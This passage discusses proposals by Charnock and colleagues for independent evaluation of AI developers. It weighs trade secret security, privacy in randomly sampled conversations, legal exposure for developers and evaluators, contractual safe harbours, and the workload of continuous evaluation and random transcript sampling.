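The most serious objection is that an evaluator who can choose any record may see unreleased models, training methods and plans that a competitor would pay for. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries already manage this security risk. Companies planning a merger share sensitive information in sealed rooms, and senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job with a bank they have supervised. AI companies could give evaluators company laptops, log what they open, and check any material that leaves the building. With strong enough rules, evaluators might be less of a risk than employees, who can sometimes move straight to a rival.

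Random sampling makes privacy harder to protect, because a random draw from customers' conversations will include very personal ones. The developer could remove names and other identifying details after the evaluator has picked the records, and the evaluator could report how many records the developer withheld. If the developer removed details before the draw, it could also hide embarrassing records. For many questions, the evaluator would need only totals, not the conversations themselves.

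Evaluations also create legal risks for developers. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, a US bank that a court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. An AI company that lets evaluators write down its faults could likewise be creating evidence for a future lawsuit, a risk it could avoid by refusing all evaluations. Contracts can require an evaluator to warn the company about a court's demand and to ask for confidential treatment. But Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear much of this risk, because an evaluation that could never reveal wrongdoing would provide little assurance. Compulsory audits, like those in Illinois, at least stop large developers from avoiding the risk by refusing.

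Evaluators face legal risks too, especially if their test accounts break a developer's terms of service. Charnock and colleagues suggest a contractual safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to sue over good-faith testing within an agreed scope. The promise should cover an evaluator's use of test accounts without requiring her to list them, since the developer could use the list to identify her requests.

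The extra work required is a stronger objection to some of these methods than to others. Continuous evaluation takes staff time on both sides, and few organisations are qualified to do it. Standard contracts and a single contact person at the company would help, but evaluators would still have less time for other work. Random sampling needn't take much more work than reading what the developer selects. An evaluator who can read 400 transcripts can read 400 random ones and estimate how common a problem is to within about five percentage points. The developer has to keep a complete log and let the evaluator draw from it, which should be fairly easy for a company that already records what its models do.
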